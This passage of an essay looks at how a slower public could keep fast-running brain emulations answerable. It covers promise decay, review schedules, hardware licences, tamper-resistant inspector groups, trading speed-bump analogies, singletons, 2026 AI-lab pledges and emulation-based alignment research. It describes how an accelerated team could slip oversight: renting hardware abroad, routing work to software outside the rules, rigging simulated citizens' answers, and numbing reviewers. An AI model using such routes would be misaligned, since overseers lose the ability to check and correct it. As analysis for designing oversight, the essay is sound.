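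Dai took this worry further in the comments on Christiano's essay on decoupling, suggesting that deliberation may have progressed this far only because of competition. Today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered or to catch up in wealth. Dai suggested that people also use beliefs to signal loyalty or status, so without competition, standards of reasoning might drift as fashions do.

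Christiano answered that he saw little evidence of societies going permanently backwards. Dai replied that nobody could have such evidence about the far future, and pointed to what looked like a severe recent decline in public debate. Dai expected bad deliberation to destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that we would lose about 10 percent to failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, that competition might prevent half of that loss, and that we would lose another 10 percent to harder failures.

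These figures are guesses, and recent political arguments are weak evidence about the next thousand years. Still, Dai's worry closely fits the proposed arrangement, because the fast team would face constant tests of its judgement while the public would have an income that didn't depend on thinking clearly.

The public would also be exposed to persuasion. People need to hear good arguments from others to deliberate, but others can use the same conversations to manipulate them. Christiano doesn't expect decoupling to solve this completely. A team running at 1,000 times human speed could spend nearly three subjective years preparing each day's briefing. The public would have trouble noticing if the team had come to prefer a particular answer.

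### Would people deliberate fast enough?

Another commenter asked whether biological humans could finish deliberating before the race to colonise space began. Christiano conceded they might not. He had imagined ten years or more of deliberation, perhaps as much as a generation, but said this "might just not be realistic".

An economy that doubled every month would double 120 times in ten years. Over that time, a group whose growth rate was even 5 percent lower would fall to 1/64 of its initial relative size. A delegate could avoid this loss if it never had to wait for its principals, but if it ran at 1,000 times human speed, they would have to trust it for 10,000 subjective years.

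Christiano's best guess was that agreements "reached at high speed" would first protect many people from a huge competitive loss, and that they would then make up their minds gradually, over years or decades. He didn't think even this was especially likely. If the agreements had to come before ordinary people could take part, fast minds would have to negotiate on the public's behalf and decide how large a share the public should keep.

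## What commitments could keep an accelerated team answerable to a slower public?

Suppose 20 researchers running at 1,000 times human speed promise on a Monday to keep consulting the public. By the following Monday they have lived with that promise for 19 years. If a public agency needs 30 days to notice a breach and respond, the researchers will live through 82 years in that time.

The members of an accelerated team may all be sincere when they promise to stay answerable to the public, but they have to keep that promise for many subjective years. During that time, rivals gain ground whenever the team waits, the members learn things the public doesn't know, and eventually somebody has a good argument for making an exception. Suppose the team runs 1,000 times faster than humans and has a 2 percent chance of abandoning the promise in any subjective year. After 30 calendar days, or about 82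 subjective years, it has only a 19 percent chance of still keeping the promise. An organisation running at human speed with the same yearly risk would have a 99.8 percent chance.

### What makes a promise binding

A binding promise needs a clear trigger. "Consult the public about important decisions" leaves the team to judge what is important, while "stop after 1,000 subjective days" doesn't. Outsiders also need a way to check whether the team stopped, and breaking the promise has to cost the team more than it gains. If G is the gain from a breach, L is the loss if somebody catches it and q is the probability that somebody does, the promise deters a selfish team only if

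qL > G

Speed raises G, the gain from a breach. Suppose a breach earns $1 million per subjective year and lasts 30 calendar days. A firm running at human speed gains about $82,000, so a $1 million fine would deter it even if the agency caught only one breach in ten. A team running 1,000 times faster gains $82 million, and at the same rate of detection the fine would have to exceed $820 million. By then the team might be able to afford the fine or have enough power to refuse to pay it.

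A slower public needs a form of control that doesn't depend on reacting quickly. If the team's hardware shuts down every evening unless an outsider renews its licence, the outsider can stop the team by doing nothing. This works only while the team can't get hardware from somebody else.

### Promises that AI laboratories have made

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

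The trigger contained a number, but OpenAI didn't say who would estimate the chance or judge whether a rival was value-aligned. It also set no penalty for breaking the pledge and gave no outsider the power to enforce it.

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published new principles that don't mention stepping aside (Euronews, 2026). Instead, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve safety problems before going further. He also promises to be open about when, how and why the principles change, but doesn't explain there what became of the pledge.

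OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the versions and finds that the 2024 revision deleted almost everything except a sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity.

A company can also change its mind as it learns, so these changes don't prove that competition weakened the promises. Altman's example is OpenAI's early nervousness about releasing its GPT-2 model, which he now considers misplaced. Still, the principles that dropped the pledge came eight years after it, and a team with a speed factor of 1,000 would live through eight years in less than three days.

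Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to let trustees from outside the company, who have no financial stake in it, choose a majority of the company's directors. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic also promised in 2023 to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It followed part of that policy in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them. In February 2026 it kept this kind of precaution, which let it continue working, but dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors did. It argued that the world could be less safe if a careful developer stopped while others went ahead.

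Outsiders with legal power have had more success. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* quotes California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who said he had secured concessions to keep OpenAI's charitable assets for their intended purpose when the company restructured. Bonta's office supervises charities in the state, so OpenAI had to deal with him. However, it is easier to delay a corporate restructuring for legal review than to delay a research race.

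### Limits on subjective time

The most direct way to keep a team within the public's reach is to cap its speed. A team running at ten times human speed would lose very little by waiting for answers, but a rival at 1,000 times human speed would finish its projects far sooner. If the work divides easily, the capped team can make up the difference by running 100 times as many copies. The public would then have just as much to follow as before, so a speed cap without a cap on total computing leaves much of the problem in place.

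A team that stops for scheduled reviews can run at full speed between them. The table compares a team of 20 that stops after each calendar day with one that stops after every 30 days. The comparison again uses five million words per subjective year as such a team's output and 2 percent as the yearly chance of abandoning a promise.

| | Stop after each day | Stop after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective time between stops | 2.7 years | 82 years |
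| Words to review at each stop | 14 million | 411 million |
| Chance the promise survives until the stop | 95 percent | 19 percent |
| Time lost if each stop takes an hour | 4 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Time lost if each stop takes a day | 50 percent | 3 percent |

If a team's growth depends entirely on its working time, and its rivals work without stopping and double in size every month, then stopping for an hour after every 24 hours of work would halve the team's size relative to theirs in about 25 months. Stopping for a full day after every 24 hours of work would halve it in two months.

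Stopping the team monthly instead of daily saves time only if the reviewers skip more of the work. If they need a day to understand a day's run, which is 1,000 subjective days of work, they need 30 days to understand a month's run, and the team spends half its time paused on either schedule. Short daily stops seem better, provided that the reviewers choose at random what to read. They would see little of the work, but the team couldn't steer them to the flattering part and would never be more than three subjective years from the next check. The stops would fail if the reviewers began to approve everything by reflex, as people can with permission requests from coding agents.

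A team could evade a calendar schedule by getting faster or adding members. A budget of subjective time closes that gap. If the public allows B years of thinking between reviews, summed over all members, a team of N minds with speed factor s reaches its next review after

365B/(Ns)

calendar days. With a budget of 55 years, 20 minds at 1,000 times human speed have to stop after one day. If they double their number or their speed, they have to stop after half a day. The difficulty is deciding what counts as thinking. A team might hand more of its work to software that isn't a mind by the official definition, so an inspector would probably have to measure computing instead of years.

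Fixed terms limit how far each member's values can move. After two subjective years, or about 17 and a half hours of outside time, every member is replaced by a fresh copy of the person who made the promise. If newcomers need three months to learn the work, the team loses an eighth of its time, along with whatever the previous members understood but never wrote down.

Fresh copies would still inherit notes, code and half-finished plans. If earlier copies wrote that consulting the public wastes time, each new group may agree. The method also gives great power to whoever keeps the saved states. Shulman thinks regularly replaced copies could supply one official for every resident of a country. He writes that such a force could uphold either a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian one.

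### Who could hold the power to stop a team?

One or two members could stay at human speed and hold a key that the others need to continue. But a key-holder would soon lose touch with her fast colleagues and depend on them to explain what they had done. She could easily end up like worker representatives on company boards who hear about a strategy after the managers have settled it. If the public chose the key-holders and replaced them often, they would at least owe the team less.

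A public agency could control the team's computing hardware through a licence that lapses unless the agency renews it. An emulation can't think without hardware, so this would give slow people power over fast ones. Honest teams would lose time whenever the agency was late renewing a licence, and a dishonest team might rent hardware abroad. Officials who could switch off the best researchers in the world might also start to use that power for themselves.

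The agency would also have to know when to refuse. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators' current intermittent oversight doesn't equip them to supervise AI agents or intervene when necessary. Accelerated teams would do much more between inspections than those agents.

Inspectors could run at the team's own speed. Shulman describes monitoring groups for treaties between states that distrust each other. Each group contains copies from every party and runs inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering. Any single member can alert the outside world. Messages must be short and public so that nobody can hide coded information in them. Operators regularly restore the inspectors from an earlier backup, so that a state can admit them without fearing that they will carry away its secrets.

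A public could adapt this by choosing inspectors who disagree with one another and with the team. The inspectors could report a breach within minutes, and the licence would lapse that evening. The arrangement only works if the inspectors differ, because a story that fooled one trusting person would also fool twenty copies of that person.

### Can anyone stand in for the public?

The team would lose much less time if emulations of ordinary citizens, running at the team's speed, could answer on the public's behalf. They could debate a question for a subjective day and reply in 86 seconds. But if they ran continuously for a month, they would live through 82 years apart from the people they represented. Operators could reset them after each question, but they would then have to relearn the background each time. The emulations would also come only from people willing to have their brains scanned.

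AI models of citizens don't require a brain scan. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and asked it to answer a social survey as each of them. The model matched their answers 85 percent as accurately as they did themselves when they retook the survey two weeks later.

Other tests have gone worse. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng et al., 2025) reports 19 studies comparing people with AI models built from detailed data about them. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answers and the model's averaged only about 0.2. The models' answers also varied less than people's, and the models were more accurate for participants who were educated, well paid and politically moderate. A team that relied on such models might serve those people best without intending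 to. Both papers used older models, and newer ones may be more accurate.

Even better models would have to extrapolate, because surveys mostly ask about familiar subjects and a fast team would want to know what people would think of discoveries they had never heard of. Small errors would also add up. A model that predicted the public's decision correctly nine times out of ten would have only a 35 percent chance of predicting ten independent decisions without a mistake. And a team that wanted a particular answer could try thousands of wordings in an afternoon until one produced it.

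Outsiders could guard against rigged answers by setting the wording of the questions and sending a random sample of them to real people, without telling the team which ones. If the team had rigged a tenth of the answers, 22 such checks would have about a 90% chance of exposing it. Only decisions with irreversible effects would always have to wait for the real reply.

Citizens' panels are slower but harder to fake. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 randomly chosen members and a chair, spent five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017 considering the country's abortion law. The fast team would experience those five months as about 400 years, so a panel would be little help with questions that come up during the work. Before the work starts, it could decide which methods the team may not use and which decisions the team must bring back.

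### What happened to speed limits in trading

Stock markets have had the clearest race for speed so far. When a share price changes in one place, prices quoted elsewhere are briefly out of date. The traders who posted those quotes rush to withdraw them while others rush to trade against them. Economists call this latency arbitrage. Because exchanges process orders one at a time, someone wins even if everyone sees the price change at once.

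Exchanges' public data omit orders that lose a race to trade. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages that included these failed orders. They found an average of 537 races a day for each share in the FTSE 100 index of large companies. The winner most often led by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A typical race was worth about £2, but races made up about 22 percent of trading volume, and six firms won 82 percent of them. Across share markets worldwide, about $5 billion a year was at stake. Ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by an estimated 17 percent.

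Cramton, Budish and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed collecting orders and matching them together in an auction, perhaps every tenth of a second. In a continuous market, a firm that is 10 microseconds faster than another wins every race between them. With an auction every tenth of a second, its head start matters only if news arrives in the last 10 microseconds before orders close, which happens one time in 10,000.

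This rule removes the reward for speed without requiring anyone to run their computer more slowly. Something similar could work for research. If a patent office treated all applications filed in the same month as simultaneous, a team that consulted the public and finished ten days after its rival would fall into a later month, and lose, about a third of the time instead of every time. But an office can do this only for rewards that it grants, and a team that can use a discovery secretly or turn it into a weapon doesn't need a patent.

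Some exchanges have tried deliberate delays, known as speed bumps. *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?* (Aramian and Comerton-Forde, 2023) reviews the evidence, including a laboratory market from *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (Khapko and Zoican, 2019). When traders in that market could cancel old quotes without delay but had to wait to trade against other people's, investment in speed fell by 20 percent. When the delay applied to everything, investment didn't change, presumably because the fastest trader still came first. Making every research team wait a day before using its results would likewise leave the fastest team in front.

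Few exchanges have adopted either remedy. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) explains why. American exchanges earn only about a hundredth of a cent per share in trading fees, but in 2015 they made between $675 million and $790 million from fast data and from space for traders' computers beside their own. In the paper's model, one exchange that ended the races would attract customers and profit. Others would then copy it, competition would drive fees back down, and they would all have lost their income from speed. So they leave things as they are. Companies that rent hardware to accelerated minds might be just as reluctant to slow them, since a customer who runs faster uses more computing each day.

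Exchanges have also abandoned limits they already had. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in auctions every five seconds until 23 March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares Taiwanese shares with Korean ones and finds that the cost of trading rose overall, though not for the less active shares. Trading volume also rose, and exchanges earn more when it does. Citadel Securities, which makes money from fast trading, compares Taiwan with Hong Kong in *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) and concludes that continuous trading lowered costs. The switch came at the start of the pandemic, which makes both comparisons less reliable.

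In 2016, the European exchange Aquis banned firms trading on their own account from taking other people's quotes. According to a study that Aramian and Comerton-Forde cite, the gap between buying and selling prices on Aquis shrank by 11 percent. Aquis later lifted the ban. It said trades were taking longer without those firms' aggressive orders, and its chief executive said customers now cared more about quick execution. A research team whose funders lost patience could drop its commitments for the same reason.

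The American exchange IEX has kept its delay of 350 millionths of a second since 2016, with permission from the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its software also updates some traders' prices while the racing orders are held up, as Markets Media's *Appeals Court Denies Citadel's Petition Against IEX Options* explains. When IEX planned a similar exchange for options, Citadel Securities sued to overturn the Commission's approval. Citadel lost in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026). In October, the clearing house OCC (2026) announced that it would settle the new exchange's trades.

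So a slower exchange can survive for a decade with a regulator's support. But IEX handled only about 2 percent of trading in its market when Aramian and Comerton-Forde wrote, because the regulator lets traders go elsewhere. Budish and colleagues think that requiring every exchange to end the speed races would work, and that a smaller intervention might be enough, such as temporarily barring others from copying the first exchange to do so. An accelerated team under a public licence would be in IEX's position if its funders could move their money to an unlicensed team.

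## When would an accelerated team have no competitors to outrun it?

A team under a public licence loses its funders if they can move their money to an unlicensed rival. It wouldn't have this problem if it were far enough ahead of everyone else, if the main powers ran it together as the world's only such project, or if an enforceable agreement slowed its rivals equally.

### What a lead can buy

Suppose a team and its rival do the same project at the same speed, but the team starts L days earlier. The rival never consults anyone, while the team asks the public n questions in sequence and waits h days for each answer. If the project takes W days of subjective work and both have a speed factor of s, the team finishes no later than its rival when

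W/s + nh ≤ W/s + L

The work takes both teams the same time, W/s, so that term cancels and leaves n ≤ L/h. A team with a 90-day lead can therefore hold at most 90 one-day consultations before the lead is gone, whether it thinks ten times or a million times faster than humans. Slower forms of consultation use up the lead sooner.

| Lead | One-day answers | Hearings with 15 days' notice | Five-month citizens' panels |
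|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 days | 90 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 years | 730 | 48 | 4 |

Thinking faster than the rival extends a team's lead only slightly. A rival running at 1,000 times human speed does ten subjective years of work in 3.65 days, so even an infinitely fast team would finish the same work only 3.65 days sooner.

The team also needs to know how long its lead is. Suppose its best estimate is 90 days, but any length from zero to 180 days is equally likely. If it spends 90 days on consultation, it has an even chance of losing the race. To keep that chance to 10 percent, it can spend only 18 days.

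Leads can also shrink without warning. A rival that is 90 calendar days from finishing at 100 times human speed has 9,000 subjective days of work left. If it rents more hardware and speeds up to 1,000 times human speed, it will finish in nine days. If it steals the team's notes or a saved copy of one of the team's researchers, the lead could disappear overnight.

A team with a long lead should still pause while it waits. If it stayed awake for 90 days at 1,000 times human speed, its members would live through 246 subjective years. If they had a 2 percent chance each subjective year of abandoning their promise to consult, they would have less than a 1 percent chance of still keeping it at the end.

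A leader stays larger than its rival for longer if consultation slows its growth only slightly. In an economy that doubles monthly, a 90-day lead is about three doublings, so the leader starts out eight times as large as its rival. The rival takes five years to catch up if consultation lowers the leader's growth rate by 5 percent, but only six months if it lowers the rate by 50 percent.

Shulman suggests that a power with a large enough economic or technological lead could disarm the others. It would then have as long as it liked to consult, but nobody outside could make it consult.

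### Why Bostrom thought the remedy might have to be global

Bostrom considers two ways to stop competition from eliminating what people value. The first is to keep minds from arising if they would sacrifice everything to multiply. He rejects this as a complete solution because some people already have such preferences, and he sees no practical and ethical way to make them disappear. The second is to change the rewards so that these minds don't win.

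He suggests taxing the most ruthlessly efficient ways of living and subsidising the ones we value. The same method could protect teams that consult the public. Suppose teams that never consult the public earn $1,000 per copy and an equal number of teams that do earn $950. Taxing the first group $25 per copy and giving the money to the second would leave both with $975 per copy.

People might not pay for this voluntarily, even if they all wanted it. A million people may hope consulting teams will still exist in a century, but each knows their contribution would make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else. A government can solve that problem within its borders by taxing people, but its economy will then grow more slowly than economies without the tax. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control this kind of evolution, because a singleton has no outside competitors.

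A singleton could be a world government, but the examples in Bostrom's *What is a singleton?* (2006) also include a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers and even a moral code that people everywhere share and enforce. A joint project or a treaty could therefore be one if it had the final say over competition between fast minds and could prevent challenges from within. Bostrom writes that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

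The argument applies only if the default path is bad. For teams that consult, how bad it is depends heavily on the size of their handicap. With a 1 percent handicap, they would lose too little ground during the emulation era to justify a world authority. At 50 percent, they would almost vanish, and such an authority might be the only thing that could save them.

### A joint project and its inspectors

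If the main powers jointly ran the only accelerated team, waiting for the public would delay its results but wouldn't help a rival. Ten one-day consultations would postpone a cure by ten days. Ten five-month citizens' panels would postpone it by more than four years, which would matter a great deal to patients.

The partners would first have to agree on which public to ask. Each would also worry that the other was running a second team in secret, so a joint project would need inspections as much as a treaty between separate teams would.

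Shulman designed his monitoring groups for governments that distrust one another. Each group runs copies from every side inside one tamper-resistant program. All the copies examine the same sensory feeds and any one of them can raise the alarm, so no government has to rely on another's inspectors. He thinks governments could expand these groups until they were testing every citizen for violations, and that the whole system could become a singleton.

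The proposal makes several demanding assumptions:

- Every side already has emulations whose loyalty it has tested.
- The program is secure even when it runs on hardware in the country under inspection.
- The host can't feed the inspectors false images or data.
- The inspectors can find every computer that could run a fast team.

Speed makes the last assumption a little easier to meet. Twenty minds running at 1,000 times human speed need as much computing hardware as 20,000 minds at human speed, so a fast team is harder to hide.

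The alarm would also have to trigger an automatic penalty, such as cutting off the cheating team's power supply, because the team could gain decades of subjective work while governments decided how to respond. The treaty would also need enough force behind it to restrain anyone who wants power for its own sake, since such a rival has no reason to agree to slow down.

### The dangers of having no rivals

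Carlsmith compares an authority that suppresses its future competitors to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He warns that people who favour central control tend to picture the best version of it and may get a much worse one. It could be totalitarian, or merely incompetent and determined to keep newcomers out, as guilds and monopolies often are.

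Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Copying minds would help such a regime last, because the regime could staff its army and police with the regularly replaced copies that Shulman describes.

A well-meaning project could also make a mistake permanent. Suppose the public approves a bad rule in good faith and the project trains every copy to follow it. If other teams had followed different rules, their results might have exposed the error. Bostrom replies that a singleton could allow experiments because it could still intervene if they went wrong, but this works only if the people in charge want to find out whether they were mistaken.

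The public would also lose some of its leverage. When several teams compete, people can support the one that listens to them, but if there were only one team, they would need another way to influence it, such as controlling its hardware.

### Selection inside a monopoly

A project with no outside rivals still has to decide which members to copy. Suppose it has a fixed number of places, and half of its members stop to consult the public. Every subjective year, the leaders retire the least productive tenth and replace them with copies of the most productive tenth. Members' output typically varies by about 20 percent, following a bell curve, and consulting lowers it by 5 percent.

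In the first year, members who consult make up about 61 percent of those the leaders retire and 39 percent of those they copy, so their share of the project falls from 50 to about 48 percent. After about 25 such yearly rounds, which take nine calendar days at 1,000 times human speed, their share is down to 10 percent.

A monopoly could change this rule to count time spent consulting as productive work, because no competitor would be there to take advantage of the lost output. But its leaders would have to want the change. They might prefer to copy colleagues who agree with them, and a colleague who insists on asking the public gives the public a chance to overrule the leaders.

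Members also compete with each other for influence. Someone who pauses for a day to wait for an answer misses 1,000 subjective days of meetings, during which her colleagues may have divided up the computing budget and promoted one another. She wouldn't lose influence if the whole project paused, so a project that wants its members to consult should probably make everyone stop at the same time.

Carlsmith notes that selection takes place at many levels and asks whether a central authority would have to stop all of it. Members of the team could also come to want power for its own sake, as they could in an open race. For example, a researcher who seeks more running time to do good work may end up wanting it regardless of the work.

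Values could drift even if the leaders copied everyone equally. The members might grow bored with people who take so long to reply, or become convinced they already know what the public would say. Without rivals, they would also have less reason to pay attention to the outside world.

Bostrom suggests a precaution he calls a safety pact. Before a mind modifies itself, it gives agents it trusts the power to reverse the change if they think its earlier self would have disapproved. One of those agents could be a copy made before the change. A project without rivals would have time for a long trial period, but the copy would share any blind spots the mind already had.

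### How close were these conditions in late 2026?

Several companies were competing to build the most capable AI. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes a suit that treats these four companies as the industry's chief rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), refers more broadly to "a sizable number of actors" that can build powerful AI.

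Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026) that Anthropic was winning the race. Its lead is hard to measure in days, because companies don't show their rivals all their work. Anthropic's conduct suggests it didn't expect a lead to protect it. It had already dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, and it was now asking the whole industry to slow down.

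In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) reported in September that the United States and China had just held their first AI dialogue. After a summit in Washington that month, the two governments announced further meetings and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

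Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what that meant. Three days earlier, his government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Those restrictions might lengthen an American lead but could also make a joint project harder to negotiate. A channel for reporting incidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it doesn't limit anyone's speed or let inspectors into a data centre.

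An agreement among companies to slow down faced a domestic legal challenge. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing its risks could keep up. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Within a week, four subscribers sued, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to a slowdown that would make paid AI services less valuable.

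Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to let companies discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said they could start without one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both regulation and antitrust exemptions. In October, the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

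The suspicion has some basis, since a slowdown that affects everyone equally preserves the leader's advantage. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one expert describes a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Most of the experts oppose a formal antitrust exemption but welcome guidance from regulators, who could review a proposed agreement in advance.

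Others wanted legislation. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) discussed a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on security risks. In *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued that state governments could already authorise companies to coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law.

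Governments could also impose the same limits on every company, so the companies wouldn't need their own agreement. The subscribers who sued say they don't object to companies asking for regulation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles Amodei proposed for such a law in November. They include outside evaluators inside laboratories, with the same kind of access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. An American law of this kind would still need a counterpart in China, and Trump and Xi had not yet defined even the minimum.

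## Should accelerated minds be used to make advanced AI safe?

A legal speed limit on AI would give safety researchers more time, but there are few of them and they think at human speed. One proposal is to emulate people who already want AI to go well and run the emulations faster than human speed. They could then spend subjective centuries on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, before anyone built a dangerously powerful system.

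In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argued for using emulations to make advanced AI safe. An emulation starts with human values, so its makers would know roughly what they were getting, whereas designing safe values for an AI from scratch leaves little room for error. Salamon noted that the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. With the same lead, a project whose emulated researchers ran at 1,000 times human speed would have 4,000 subjective years for safety work. Computers would also seem to improve more slowly to these researchers, so they would have longer to study each generation of AI before the next one arrived.

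*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about a plan to upload people before 2040, describes uploading as attractive because it offers a third option besides slowing AI down or making alignment researchers more productive.

A four-year lead would give the team plenty of time to consult the public. If it paused for half of the lead, it could wait a day for each of 730 answers and still do 2,000 subjective years of work in the other half. Keeping its commitments for that long would be harder. With a 99.9 percent chance of keeping them through each subjective year, it would have about a one-in-seven chance of keeping them through all 2,000.

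Salamon didn't think it would be safe to stop at emulation, because emulated researchers could build AGI sooner than humans could, and competition among emulations could also destroy values. She thought emulation probably improved the odds of a good outcome, but she was least sure whether anyone could make it arrive before AGI.

### Could emulation research do harm?

Emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and Salamon pointed out that progress in all three would also speed up brain-like AI. Some critics conclude that emulation research is harmful by default. They argue that researchers would understand some of the brain's mechanisms, such as the rules by which neurons learn, well enough to copy them long before anyone could emulate a whole person. AI developers would then use those mechanisms to build more capable systems. On this view, a project that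 solved from 5 to 95 percent of the problem would do harm, and the benefit would come only at the end.

A project could try to keep its results secret, but the critics doubt that such a large project could avoid leaks. It could also try to copy brains without understanding them, but the critics expect it would need partial models to test its methods. They worry less about maps of the brain's wiring, which don't reveal how neurons learn. They also concede that AI seems to have borrowed little from neuroscience so far, which they attribute to neuroscience's limited progress.

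A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, considers the danger small, estimating that a $100 million investment in emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. This estimate doesn't fully answer the critics, who worry about a project that comes close to succeeding. A project large enough to produce an emulation would probably also be large enough to produce dangerous knowledge.

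Critics also worry that an uploaded person could become very powerful through fast thinking and self-modification while cut off from humanity. The first fast emulation might have no colleagues at its own speed, so it would lack the close-knit team that Hanson expects. Critics who raise this danger can still think it worth accepting, because they believe AI will otherwise probably wipe out humanity.

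The argument from human values also depends on the copy being accurate. If engineers used machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge of the brain, the result might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then gradually diverge from human behaviour, because it would learn in ways no human does. The memo compares small errors in the rules for changing synapses to long-term drug use, which leaves someone recognisable but with a different personality and emotional responses.

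The physician Max Schons expects an even bigger gap. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, he predicts that the first emulations will be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals. Choosing a trustworthy person to scan then wouldn't help, since the emulation wouldn't be a copy of any one person. Schons originally studied emulation as a way to reduce risks from AI and is now less certain that it would help.

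### Could emulation arrive in time?

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for models that reproduce the internal causes of a brain's behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary doesn't qualify. It might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. The report estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

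The main obstacle is a shortage of data on how neurons connect. The cost of tracing one neuron's connections has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. Schons calculates that it would have to fall to one cent for a complete map of a human brain to cost about $1 billion. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain mapped in this detail is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the whole brain.

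Researchers also need recordings of what the neurons do, which are harder to get. Nobody has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain. The best recordings of a worm with about 300 neurons cover half of them for a few minutes.

Computing power is less of a problem. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120th of natural speed and covered about five minutes of brain activity. But the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show individual cells. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator that works at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, but neither system is a copy of a particular person's mind.

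In March 2026, a video of a virtual fly persuaded many people that the field had suddenly advanced. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company connected an existing model of about 140,000 fly neurons to an existing virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes signals from the body's senses to the brain model, reads the activity of a few output neurons and uses it to move the body. For example, when virtual dust gathers on the antennae, the fly stops to groom itself.

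Eon Systems warns against treating its simulated fly as proof that wiring alone can reproduce an animal's full range of behaviour, and it acknowledges several limits. Its engineers chose by hand how strongly brain activity should affect movement, and separate software that imitates real flies controls the walking. What the fly sees barely affects what it does. The model mostly leaves out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

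Two weeks later, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues trained a network with a worm's wiring to walk in a virtual fly's body, so lifelike walking is weak evidence of a fly-like brain. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the company's model was "not a full blown copy of a fly". *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* adds that Eon's model seemed to lack the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

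A September 2026 map filled that gap in the wiring data by covering the whole central nervous system of an adult male fly, with more than 166,000 neurons (Tom's Hardware, *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*). Programmers soon used the map in demonstrations that played video games. But Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations didn't run all the way from sensation to movement. The map counts the connections between neurons but doesn't give their exact strengths or delays.

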